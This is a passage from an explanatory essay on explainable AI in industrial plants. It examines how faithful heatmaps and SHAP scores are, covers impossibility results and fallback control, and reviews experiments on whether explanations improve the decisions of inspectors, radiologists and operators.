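A model can also output an estimate of its uncertainty. One way to get this estimate is to train several models on different samples of the data and compare their predictions. If five models predict that the reactor's temperature in ten minutes will be between 171 and 174°C, an operator has more reason to rely on them than if their predictions range from 150 to 195°C. But all five may make the same mistake. TR 5469 notes that classifiers often fail silently by giving wrong answers with high confidence. Engineers should therefore check a model's confidence against results. Of 100 outputs with 90% confidence, about 90 should be right.

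*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes basing a car's safety case on a monitor that detects failures of the AI component and switches the car to a safe state. Engineers can then concentrate on verifying the monitor. This is attractive if the monitor is much simpler than the AI component, but engineers still have to measure how many failures the monitor misses and check that it does not share the AI component's weaknesses.

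### Fallback to ordinary control

Once a monitor raises an alarm, something other than the AI has to run the process. CISA recommends setting thresholds in advance for returning to a system without AI, and keeping either conventional automation or manual control available. For the reactor, a conventional controller might hold the temperature at a steady 160°C, which wastes some capacity but is predictable. Switching everything off is not always safe, since a process may need a pump to keep it cool.

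A human fallback also has weaknesses. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who does not know there is black ice on the road. She cannot see why her automated car is going so slowly, so she takes over and makes matters worse. A control-room operator might similarly override a model that has cut the feed for a good reason. In such cases a short explanation would itself be a safety measure, which is a reason not to replace explanations entirely with independent protection.

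### Dust, lighting and untested conditions

Critics of this approach point out that a test covers only the conditions in which it was run. Suppose a model checks photographs of castings for defects, and all the defective castings in its training photographs lay on a dusty bench, so it learned to treat dust as a sign of a defect. The engineers then test it on 3,000 more defective castings from the same bench, and it catches every one. The 3/n rule puts its miss rate below 1 in 1,000, but after someone cleans the bench, it misses one in five.

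The calculation was correct, but it applied only to castings on a dusty bench. TR 5469 identifies the same assumption, that test data must be sufficiently similar to the data a model will process in production. A heatmap might have exposed the problem before the cleaning by highlighting the dust instead of the cracks. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* argues that opacity is a problem in medicine partly because it can make it harder to ensure that a model works beyond the cases used to develop it.

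Supporters of testing can reply that the engineers ran a poor test and should have varied the dust, lighting and camera on purpose. Targeted tests can be small. If the model misses one defect in five on a clean bench, photographing 14 defective castings there gives a 96% chance of seeing at least one miss. TR 5469 suggests including rare but serious events more often than they occur in practice. A reassuring heatmap covers only one photograph and proves nothing about the next, and CISA considers it an open question whether explanation tools are adequate for operational technology.

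I find this reply convincing about what should count as proof, but it doesn't explain how anyone would think to test for dust. An experienced inspector might suggest it, or someone might get the idea from a heatmap. Explanations can therefore help people design the tests, even if the inspector on the line never sees one.

Independent protection also needs a danger that an instrument can measure and a safe action to take, and the reactor has both. For castings, the plant could pressure-test a sample of the parts that the camera passes. But no sensible cap on orders would catch a planner who counts a promotion twice. And knowing that the scoring model is right 99% of the time doesn't help a supplier that lost a contract because the buyer recorded its deliveries wrongly.

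## Whether explanations report what the model did

Engineers can use a heatmap to discover that an inspection model relies on dust only if the heatmap highlights what the model used. If it highlights a crack instead, they may approve a model they should have rejected. Rudin argues that a simple explanation must sometimes be wrong, but her argument doesn't establish how often. Researchers have tried to measure how faithful explanations are to the model by scrambling the model, by removing the inputs an explanation names, and by comparing several explanations of the same output.

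### Scrambling the model

A network's weights are the numbers it learns in training. If engineers replace them with random numbers, the network can no longer judge castings, so a heatmap of its verdict should look very different. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers by randomising each network layer by layer, starting from the output, and comparing the new heatmaps with the original. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could memorise but not use to classify new images.

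Grad-CAM, which builds a heatmap from the network's final grids, passed because its heatmaps changed when layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which gives finer detail, failed because its heatmaps stayed the same however many layers were randomized. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without learning anything. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a baseline, gave a mixed result. After several layers were randomized, its positive and negative scores no longer matched the original, but its picture of a bird still looked like a bird, so anyone judging by eye could have missed the change.

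*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can distort these results. It put more than one object in each image and trained networks to use a particular one, so the right area to highlight was known. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. The paper still accepts that a heatmap should depend on the model it explains.

A method can pass such checks and still be useless to an inspector. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) tested heatmaps on wafer maps, which show where the failed chips lie on a silicon disc. For one network, Grad-CAM put nearly the same blob of heat in the upper-left corner of every wafer, whatever the defect. For another, the blob was usually in a lower corner. Both networks had a balanced accuracy of about 90%, so they were clearly using something in the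 images. But the correlation between the heat and the positions of the failed chips was only 0.04 for one and 0.02 for the other.

### Removing the inputs that supposedly matter

A deletion test removes inputs in order of their scores and measures how quickly the model's output changes. For a wafer map, the software blanks the highest-scoring pixels first and tracks the network's confidence in its original classification. The deletion score is the average confidence over the whole process. A low deletion score is good because it means confidence fell early.

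Jia and colleagues ran this test on four networks. They used Grad-CAM for three and attention rollout for the fourth, a vision transformer. Attention rollout traces how a transformer passes information between patches of an image. They then repeated the test, blurring the pixels instead of blanking them.

| Network and heatmap method | Deletion score, pixels blanked | Deletion score, pixels blurred |
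|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attention rollout had by far the best score with blanking and almost the worst with blurring. Jia and colleagues prefer blanking for wafer maps, because blurring a small cluster of failed chips can leave enough of it for the network to recognise. Their reason is sensible, but a supplier who wanted a different method to win could have chosen blurring. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, reports that the results also depend on the size of the removed patches and on whether the test tracks the model's prediction or the correct answer.

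A slower method called RISE covers random parts of the image 4,000 times and records how the network's confidence changes. With blanking, it scored between 0.09 and 0.13 on all four networks, so the networks could be explained much better than they had been with Grad-CAM. But on photographs of manufactured objects, Grad-CAM beat RISE on all three networks where both were tested. A plant therefore can't choose a heatmap method based on results from different images.

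Tests on sensor data give similarly mixed results. In *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on simulated sensor records from NASA to predict how many operating cycles a jet engine had left. They then erased the 20% of readings that each explanation method scored highest and measured how far the forecast moved. It moved by about 36 cycles for Integrated Gradients, 35 for occlusion, and only 13 for the attention weights inside a transformer. Nguyen and colleagues advise engineers not to use attention weights to identify the sensor behind a forecast, since in their setup these weights could score only moments in time.

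The attention result came from a different network, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Nguyen and colleagues also don't report how much the forecast moves when a random 20% of readings are erased, which might be a good deal too.

*NVExplain* (2026) includes that control in a test of forecasting models. It takes the past values that an explanation method ranks highest and replaces them with averages. The explanation passes only if the forecast changes by a minimum amount and by clearly more than it does after replacing random or low-ranked values. TimeSHAP, a version of SHAP for sequences, passed 99.1% of the time on data from an electricity transformer but only 44.4% of the time on flu data. On exchange rates, attention weights passed 13.3% of the time, less often than a random ranking (17.3%). A demand planner should therefore want results from tests on her own products' sales histories.

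Two reasonable removal tests can disagree about the same explanation. Suppose a pump's vibration, temperature and motor current are all high. The model starts from a risk of 0.10, adds 0.40 if vibration, temperature or both are high, and adds 0.20 if current is high, for a total of 0.70. One explanation names vibration as the main reason, and another names current.

| Reading named | Risk if only this reading is high | Risk if only this reading returns to normal |
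|---|---|---|
| Vibration | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Current | 0.30 | 0.50 |

A sufficiency test keeps only the reading that the explanation names and checks how much of the risk remains. Vibration does better than current on this test. Current does better on a comprehensiveness test, which removes the named reading and checks how much the risk falls, because removing vibration changes nothing while the temperature is still high.

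Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such tests check different claims about the model, and that people should choose a test based on how they will use the explanation. Their case study concerns letters to people who were refused credit, but the argument also applies to industrial plants. A technician who suspects a faulty sensor needs the comprehensiveness test because she wants to know whether the alarm would stop without that sensor's readings.

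### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists cared most about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the output.

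Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. When the methods explained how a model classified news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on the position of fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. For images, agreement depended on the size of the pieces being ranked. LIME and SHAP ranked whole segments of an image almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90, but Integrated Gradients and a related method had a correlation of only 0.001 when they ranked individual pixels. In a separate survey, 86% of responses indicated that practitioners resolved disagreements between methods by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve them.

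LIME and SHAP measure different things, so a large SHAP score and a small LIME weight for the same input can both be correct. Agreement between two methods doesn't prove that their explanations are faithful to the model, because both may make the same mistake. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for stating the assumptions behind attribution scores when reporting them. One important assumption is how the software handles an input when it treats the value as unknown.

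### Two sensors that always agree

Suppose a pump has two temperature sensors, A and B, which always show the same value. The model reads only A, and outputs 1 (alarm) when A is high and 0 when A is normal. In past records the temperature was high half the time, so the average output is 0.5. Both sensors are now high and the model outputs 1, which is 0.5 above the average. SHAP divides this difference between the two sensors.

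To do this, the software has to work out what the model would output given only one reading. The marginal version keeps that reading fixed and fills in the other from past records, as if the two were unrelated. When B is high, it still fills in a high A half the time, so the average output stays at 0.5. The conditional version uses only records that match the known reading. A was high in every record where B was high, so the average output rises to 1.

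| | Marginal version | Conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| Average output, neither reading known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only A known to be high | 1 | 1 |
| Only B known to be high | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both known to be high | 1 | 1 |
| Credit to A | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Credit to B | 0 | 0.25 |

SHAP averages each sensor's credit over both orders of adding the sensors. In the conditional version, whichever sensor comes first gets the whole 0.5, so each averages 0.25. In the marginal version, adding B never changes the prediction, so B gets no credit.

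The marginal scores would be more useful to a technician who thinks the alarm is false. She would use them to check sensor A first, and recalibrating A could stop the alarm. If she used the conditional scores, she might start with B, but no repair to B could affect the output.

The conditional scores are more useful if she wants to know which instruments carry information about overheating. They show that B would serve as a backup if A failed and engineers retrained the model. She might conclude from the marginal scores that B is worthless and remove it.

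Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give a mathematical version of this example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They argue for the marginal scores, because an input that the model ignores should get no credit. They note that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional scores but approximated them with marginal ones. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right choice depends on the application. Janzing and colleagues seem to have the better argument when the goal is to find out what the model did.

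The marginal version has a weakness when a model reads both sensors, because it tests combinations that never occur in the plant, such as A normal and B high. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) points out that the model's responses to these inputs, which are far from its training data, then affect the scores.

The plant could also give both sensors one shared score, so "bearing temperature" would get 0.5 under either version. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs can fail even on simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and recommends crediting groups of inputs instead. A shared score is easier to interpret, but the technician can't tell from it which sensor to recalibrate.

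### What changes after retraining

Since A and B are interchangeable in the data, the next version of the model might read B instead. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. The proof takes only a few lines:

- A faithful ranking puts A first for a model that relies on A, and B first for a model that relies on B.
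- A stable ranking stays the same after retraining, so it must give both models the same order.
- A complete ranking always puts one input ahead of the other, so it cannot report a tie.

No ranking can meet all three conditions. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They also found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

The proposed remedy is to retrain the model at least 25 times and average the SHAP scores. This reduces reversals in the ranking to below 1%, but inputs like A and B are then ranked as tied. The average suits an engineer who wants to know which measurements generally matter. It is less helpful to a technician facing an alarm, because it combines scores from at least 25 models and only one of those models raised the alarm.

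Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect in their jet-engine networks. Adding a little noise to the sensor readings barely changed the ranking of inputs, with a correlation of 0.98 between the old and new scores for every method. The correlation was 0.63 for Integrated Gradients and 0.56 for occlusion between two networks that differed only in their random starting point. The explanations may still have been faithful, since the two networks may have relied on different readings. But a maintenance department that builds a checklist from one model's explanations should review the checklist after the model is retrained.

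### Why a score doesn't predict the model's next output

A positive SHAP score for temperature doesn't show that cooling the pump would lower the predicted risk, though operators may read it that way. Suppose a model uses only temperature and predicts a risk of 0.60 at 80°C, compared with an average prediction of 0.30. SHAP must then give temperature a score of +0.30. If the predicted risk rises steadily with temperature, cooling the pump to 78°C lowers it. If the predicted risk instead peaks at 75°C and then falls, cooling to 78°C raises it, although the score is the same.

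Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general result of this kind. It covers methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose scores add up to the difference from the baseline and which score each input separately when the inputs don't interact. Suppose someone uses such a score to decide whether a model has a certain behaviour near the current case, such as a rising output. If the type of model is flexible enough, as neural networks usually are, then

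sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is how often the person recognises models that have the behaviour, and specificity is how often she recognises models that lack it. Both are worst-case figures over all the models she might face. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, so the theorem implies that she cannot guarantee a balanced accuracy above 50%.

Because the models a plant trains might be easier to interpret than the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, with ten networks for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing when used to tell whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. LIME and other local methods could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method they tried was about as good as guessing.

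*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for some functions, Shapley values can give an input that is irrelevant to a prediction a higher score than a relevant one. The proof doesn't show how common such functions are in practice.

These results don't undermine every use of SHAP. The Hitachi ABB chip factory tested what the scores suggested before relying on it, so a misleading score would have wasted some time but would not have determined the factory's decision. An operator who wants to know how the model would respond to 78°C can have the software enter that value and run the model again, which is simpler and which Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend.

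### The model and the machine

Entering 78°C as a pump's temperature changes a number in the software but does not affect the pump. Janzing and colleagues distinguish in the same way between the number that enters the algorithm and the real quantity it measures. An explanation that attributes the output to temperature can therefore be completely faithful to the model without identifying the worn bearing that caused the heat.

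A faithful heatmap can also look wrong. If the casting model relies on dust, the heatmap highlights the dust, and an inspector may mistake the model's fault for an error in the heatmap.

An unfaithful heatmap can also look right. Jia and colleagues measured how well heatmaps overlapped with defects that people had marked on photographs of manufactured objects, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). The vision transformer's heatmaps had the best overlap, at 0.24, against 0.10 to 0.14 for the other three networks. An inspector would probably have found them the most convincing, but they had the worst deletion score, at 0.77, against 0.41 to 0.67 for the others.

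This limits what a plant can learn by checking whether explanations match known defects. Ahangar and colleagues used this check on their explanations for castings and machine noise, and did not develop numerical measures of explanation quality. A match suggests that the model has learned something sensible, provided the explanation is faithful. Even this check is difficult for vibration data because real datasets don't include the correct explanation of a fault, as *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (2025) notes.

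### Explanations in words

Some assistants explain alarms or plans in sentences. Paterakis and colleagues propose software agents that use a language model to rewrite technical explanations for different users. Darm and colleagues' prototype for ore crushing similarly puts SHAP scores into words.

When a system scores the influence of each input and then describes those scores in text, engineers can test the two steps separately. They can run a deletion test on the scores and check whether the text names the same inputs, with the right direction and size of effect. If each step is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right only 81% of the time.

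The problem is harder when a language model makes the judgement itself and then gives its reasons. The model generates text piece by piece, basing each piece on the text so far. It generates its stated reasons the same way, and nothing in the process guarantees that they describe the calculation behind the answer. For example, the model may have learned from human writing that engineers usually blame a valve for low flow, and it can repeat that reasoning whatever led it to name the valve. Asking for the reasons before the answer doesn't solve this, because the answer may still depend on something the reasons leave out.

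Suppose an assistant receives the sensor readings and the shift log, in which someone has written "probably the valve again". The assistant diagnoses a valve fault and gives low flow and falling pressure as its reasons. Engineers can delete the note and rerun the assistant on the same readings. If it now diagnoses a pump fault, the note may have influenced the first answer without appearing in the reasons. They should run both versions many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

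Researchers also need to know whether their tests of written explanations work. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) edits language models to establish which explanations are faithful, then measures how often a test prefers the faithful one. If a model answers that Rihanna is not a researcher because it has stored that she is a singer, an explanation that cites her album sales is unfaithful, even if the sales figure is true. A plant can't apply the deletion results for sensor readings and wafer maps to written explanations, because those tests measured numerical scores.

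### A test for a particular plant

The best test for a plant imitates the decision the explanation is meant to help with. Suppose technicians use the explanation's top-ranked reading to choose which sensor to check after a pump warning. Engineers can take a set of past warnings, replace the top-ranked reading in each with a value from a healthy period under similar running conditions, rerun the model, and count how often the warning disappears.

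They should then do the same with a randomly chosen reading and with the reading furthest from normal. An operator can already find the reading furthest from normal without explanation software, so an explanation that does no better isn't worth paying for. Readings from sensors that duplicate each other need to be replaced together as well as separately, because the warning may persist as long as one of them is high.

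The engineers should choose the replacement values and the pass mark before they see any results, since a different way of removing inputs reversed the ranking of the wafer heatmaps. If the explanation passed this test on all of about 60 separate warnings, the 3/n rule would put its failure rate below one in 20. The engineers would have to repeat the test after retraining the model.

For an inspection camera, engineers can also create a case with a known answer. They can put a small mark on every defective casting in a set of training photographs and train a copy of the model on them. If the copy stops detecting defects when they erase the mark, it relies on the mark, and a faithful heatmap should highlight the mark. This tests the heatmap method only on the copy, so they would still need a deletion test on the model the plant uses.

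None of these tests shows whether the top-ranked reading leads technicians to the broken part. To check that, the plant has to record what they find when they open the machine and compare it with the explanation.

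## Whether explanations help operators decide better

An explanation can match the model's calculation exactly and still not help an inspector decide better. The inspector may ignore it, or be misled by taking it as proof that the model is right. Researchers have to show explanations to some people and withhold them from others to test whether they improve decisions. Few have done this with industrial workers doing their own jobs. The clearest result comes from a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, in the summer of 2021.

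### Circuit boards at Siemens

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, asked factory workers to approve or reject printed circuit boards from photographs. The team includes all three researchers from the chip-factory study. Each worker judged the same 200 boards, 28 of which had a missing, wrong or faulty component. Workers could compare each board with a photograph of a faultless one. They had 35 minutes, about ten seconds per board, which matched working conditions.

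An AI model gave every board a quality score from 0 to 100. Workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often. The researchers randomly assigned workers to see either the score alone or the score with a heatmap of the suspected defects. They excluded eight of the 56 participants, six because they ran out of time and two for obvious misbehaviour. The remaining 48 had 13.8 years of experience on average and made 9,600 assessments.

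The counts in this table are averages per worker, calculated from the published percentages.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards missed, of 28 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Good boards rejected, of 172 | 8 | 0.7 | 3 |
| Correct AI predictions overruled, of 195 | 13 | 3 | – |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled, of 5 | 4.3 | 4.8 | – |

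The heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 12. Most of the gain came from workers overruling the model less often when it was right. They overruled 1.4% of its correct predictions with heatmaps and 6.5% without, which prevented about ten errors per worker. They also overruled more of its wrong predictions, 96.9% instead of 86.4%, but this prevented only about half an error per worker because the model was wrong on five boards. Speed did not change noticeably, at 4.88 seconds per board with heatmaps and 5.01 without.

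Workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI would have done alone. The AI had flagged at least four of the five defective boards they missed. A plant could catch many of these without explanations by requiring a second look before anyone approves a flagged board.

With heatmaps, 73.1% of workers outperformed the AI, but the average margin was small. In roughly 16 minutes of work, they missed about as many defects as the AI and rejected about two fewer good boards. If a board costs less than paying an inspector for seven or eight minutes, the plant might do better to let the AI decide alone. This assumes the AI stays as accurate as it was in the experiment. Senoner and colleagues note that dust or a change in lighting can always cause wrong predictions, and a plant with no inspectors would have nobody to notice them.

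The experiment had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether the score alone helped or hurt. The figures on overruling wrong predictions depend on the same five boards, and workers might respond differently to other mistakes. Defects made up 14% of the boards, more than workers would normally see, though this was the same for both groups.

The heatmap was also an unusually convenient explanation because it marked places where a board seemed to differ from a faultless one. A worker could look straight at the marked component and compare it with the reference photograph, though she did not learn why the score was 62 instead of 85. When the researchers repeated the task with people recruited online, who had no experience with circuit boards, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, so most of the benefit evidently did not depend on expertise.

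### Radiologists and wrong predictions

The same paper reports a second experiment, in which 113 US radiologists each examined 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Again, everyone saw an AI score, and a randomly selected group also saw a heatmap. Balanced accuracy was 83.8% with the heatmap and 79.1% without it, compared with 82.2% for the AI alone. Speed was again about the same in both groups.

But the radiologists did not become better at recognising the AI's mistakes. They overruled 57.7% of its wrong predictions without heatmaps and only 50.8% with them. They also followed more of its correct predictions, 82.1% instead of 72.4%. The heatmaps seem to have made them more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, and this helped because the AI was right on 45 of the 50 images. (The drop in overruling wrong predictions amounts to about a third of an image per radiologist, so it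 could easily be chance.)

On average, each radiologist with heatmaps overruled about 4.4 fewer correct predictions than those without, and accepted about 0.35 more wrong ones. That trade-off is worthwhile unless accepting a wrong prediction does more than about 13 times as much harm as overruling a correct one. It was probably harmless for these radiologists, because both groups found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions and the improvement came from fewer false alarms. At the illustrative maintenance prices used earlier, a missed failure costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, so a heatmap that made technicians more willing to accept "no fault" could lose money while raising their accuracy.

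Senoner and colleagues also discuss an earlier study in which explanations improved the accuracy of hospital diagnoses by only 1.5 points. Its participants saw some deliberately biased AI as well, which may have made them trust the explanations less. Conditions in a plant whose model sometimes goes badly wrong may be closer to those in that study than to those in the Siemens experiment.

### A readable model that employees overruled

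At Tapestry, the fashion group that owns Coach and Kate Spade, employees called allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. In a field experiment, they received recommendations from a readable model for half of their decisions and from an opaque one for the other half. When allocators felt very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations from the opaque model than from the readable one and got better results with it, according to *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022).

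The readable model was a weighted average of the past three weeks' sales. Suppose a store sold 10, 20 and 30 handbags in those weeks, and the weights are 20%, 30% and 50%. The recommendation is 2 + 6 + 15 = 23 bags. An allocator who expected to send 15 can see that the latest week contributed most of the total. She may decide that a tour group inflated that week's sales, and send only 15. She might be right, but it's easy to think of a reason why almost any week was unusual.

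DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting". From 31 interviews with 14 employees, including ten decision makers, they concluded that allocators overruled the readable model because they overestimated how well they understood its workings. Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, adds that the overruling led to more frequent stockouts and lower sales and revenue in cases where the two models performed about equally well.

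This result challenges the case for readable models, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of readability. According to Brown, the opaque model used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays. An allocator who knew that the readable model ignored an upcoming holiday had a good reason to change its recommendation. The allocators also knew that their colleagues had helped develop and test the opaque model, and the researchers think this made them more willing to accept it. A cleaner test would use one model and show its formula to only some of the allocators.

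Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though. The Inclusive Design Research Centre summarises a series of experiments in which greater transparency made people worse at noticing and correcting a model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A pump operator who checks six small contributions to a risk score may not notice that the sensor behind one of them reads an impossible temperature.

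### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each comparison as Hedges' g:

g = (average of the combination − average of whichever did better alone) ÷ standard deviation

The pooled value was −0.23 (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores on a task typically vary by ten points, people and AI together would score 2.3 points below the better of the two working alone. Together they scored higher than people working alone (g = 0.64), so the AI helped people, but they would often have scored higher still by simply following it.

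Neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. Whether the person or the AI was better at the task to begin with mattered more. When people were better, the combination outperformed either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier study.

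| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |

The ceiling is the share of cases in which the person or the AI, or both, would be right if their errors were independent. For birds, it is about 95% (1 − 0.19 × 0.27). People came close to that ceiling because they could usually tell when to trust themselves. With hotel reviews, they did only slightly better than chance, and they seem to have been no better at judging when the AI was wrong.

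The meta-analysis doesn't refute the Siemens result, because it averages over many tasks. It compared experiments that used explanations with others that did not, and the two groups differed in other ways too. At Siemens, workers with and without explanations did the same task with the same AI. Many of the pooled experiments also used online workers or students. Still, the Siemens gain may not carry over to a task where explanations are harder to use.

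Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same experiments and suggest why explanations so often failed. In a typical study, people made about 30 decisions in a single session and never found out whether they had been right. When people got explanations and also learned the outcomes, the person and the AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.30, though the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48). With explanations but no outcomes, they did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). Without explanations, learning the outcomes made no clear difference.

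This makes sense, because an explanation can show a person what kind of case the model is dealing with, but she has to see the outcomes to learn how well the model does on such cases. The evidence is tentative, because only 24 of the results came from people who had both explanations and outcomes. No study varied whether participants learned the outcomes, so the studies that provided them may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

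Industrial jobs differ a good deal in whether and when operators learn if a decision was right. A technician who opens a machine finds out within hours whether the warning was genuine, but if she leaves it closed she may learn nothing until it breaks. A control-room operator who stops a pump early may never know whether it would have failed. An inspector learns about the boards she wrongly approved only if a later test catches them and someone tells her. A company that pays for explanations should probably also pay for a weekly list of what happened after each warning.

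### When checking is quicker than redoing the task

A simple hypothesis would reconcile much of this evidence. Explanations may help when they let a person check the model's answer faster than she could work it out herself. Let r be the time she needs to do the task from scratch, c the time she needs to check the explanation, and u the share of cases in which she is still unsure afterwards and has to do the task anyway. Checking saves time on average if

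c + u × r < r

Suppose an inspector needs ten seconds to examine a whole circuit board and two seconds to examine the one component marked by a heatmap. If she is still unsure one time in five and then examines the whole board, checking takes her 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 seconds on average. A radiologist might also need ten seconds for a whole X-ray, and three for the marked area. If four times in five she can't tell whether the marked shadow is a lesion and has to examine the whole X-ray, checking takes her 3 + 0.8 × 10 = 11 seconds on average, so she is better off ignoring the heatmap or, if she is in a hurry, accepting it without checking. These times are invented, but a difference like this would explain why heatmaps helped the Siemens workers correct the AI's mistakes but did not help the radiologists.

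The hypothesis fits Tapestry too. An allocator can check the readable model's arithmetic in seconds, but she has no reason to doubt it. She wants to know how many handbags the store will sell, and she can't use the formula to check that before the week is over.

Some of the Siemens results fit the hypothesis less well. Workers with heatmaps were not significantly faster, so if checking saved them time, they must have spent it on the rest of the board. The researchers recorded decisions and times but not where workers looked, so the data cannot confirm this. Workers with heatmaps also corrected nearly all of the AI's mistakes, including missed defects. The hypothesis suggests that a heatmap should be of little use when the AI wrongly approves a board, because there is then no strong mark to check. But a heatmap may have shown a faint mark even on a board that scored above 90.

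More importantly, none of these experiments varied how long an explanation took to check, and a hypothesis fitted to known results needs a new test. The hypothesis still gives a plant a simple first question to ask about any explanation software: what could the operator look at to find out that the model was wrong?

### Operators in copper and pulp plants

Control-room operators rarely have a reference photograph. Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, tested explanations of two forecasting models on site with eight operators in copper mining and six in paper-pulp manufacturing. Several of the researchers work for ABB, and the study is part of an EU-funded project on explainable AI for the process industry. One model forecast the result of flotation, which separates copper minerals from ground rock, and the other forecast Kappa,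 a measure of how well the pulping process is going.

The operators saw a dashboard with the forecast, the model's past accuracy, a matrix showing how important each sensor was to the forecast, and the history of each sensor. Most of them did not understand the matrix at first glance, but it led them to look at the high-ranking sensors first, which is useful in a plant with hundreds of sensors. Operators with less knowledge of AI commonly assumed that the important sensors would cause the predicted change.

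Some people were puzzled that Kappa was important for forecasting Kappa. If the model predicts the next value mostly from the last one because pulp quality changes slowly, the last value deserves its high score, but an operator can't use it to improve the pulp. The copper model also used inputs such as the day of the month, which made no sense to people who think about the process in terms of flows and chemicals.

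The operators also misread other parts of the dashboard. The model only made forecasts, but most thought it adjusted the important features by itself to improve the results, and a few believed it could act on the process directly, for instance by changing the dose of chemicals. Zhang and colleagues suspect the operators expected it to work like the automatic controls they already use. This mistake is more dangerous than misreading a chart, because an operator who believes the model is already correcting a problem may wait for it to do so.

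Some operators also misread the bands showing past accuracy as the limits within which copper recovery or Kappa ought to stay. Even after the researchers explained the bands, participants generally did not use them to judge the forecast. A statement such as "forecasts like this were within two points of the result on 8 of the last 10 days" might work better, although the researchers did not test one.

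Operators interpreted forecasts as they do in their normal work, by looking for patterns across several sensors and inferring what was happening in the plant. The dashboard made this tedious, because they had to find one sensor, remember its value and scroll to the next. One operator said that being able to compare variables, as the present control system allows, would increase trust in the tool. A sensible design would use the importance scores to choose three or four sensors and plot them together in the trend display that operators already know.

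The published results come mainly from interviews, with no comparison group, so they can't show that a better dashboard would lead to better decisions. They do provide convincing evidence that operators misunderstand explanations. If operators assume that a factor with a high importance score is a cause, making the score reflect the model more accurately will not help them.

### Faster responses and lower awareness

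Mietkiewicz and colleagues used the simulated formaldehyde plant to compare the performance of two groups, although the 48 participants were mostly chemical engineering students. One group of 23 had on-screen procedures, and the other 25 had both the procedures and the AI support system built on an influence diagram. The simulator had 80 alarms, some of them irrelevant. The researchers measured the average time to the first control action and to the main adjustment.

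| Fault | First action, without and with AI | Main adjustment, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control fails | 276 s and 107 s | 339 s and 259 s |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | 267 s and 63 s | 361 s and 155 s |
| Temperature control fails | 190 s and 117 s | 788 s and 680 s |

Operators took their first action significantly sooner for the first two faults, but made the main adjustment significantly sooner only for the second. The third fault was more complicated and needed a field operator to repair it, and there were no statistically significant differences for it.

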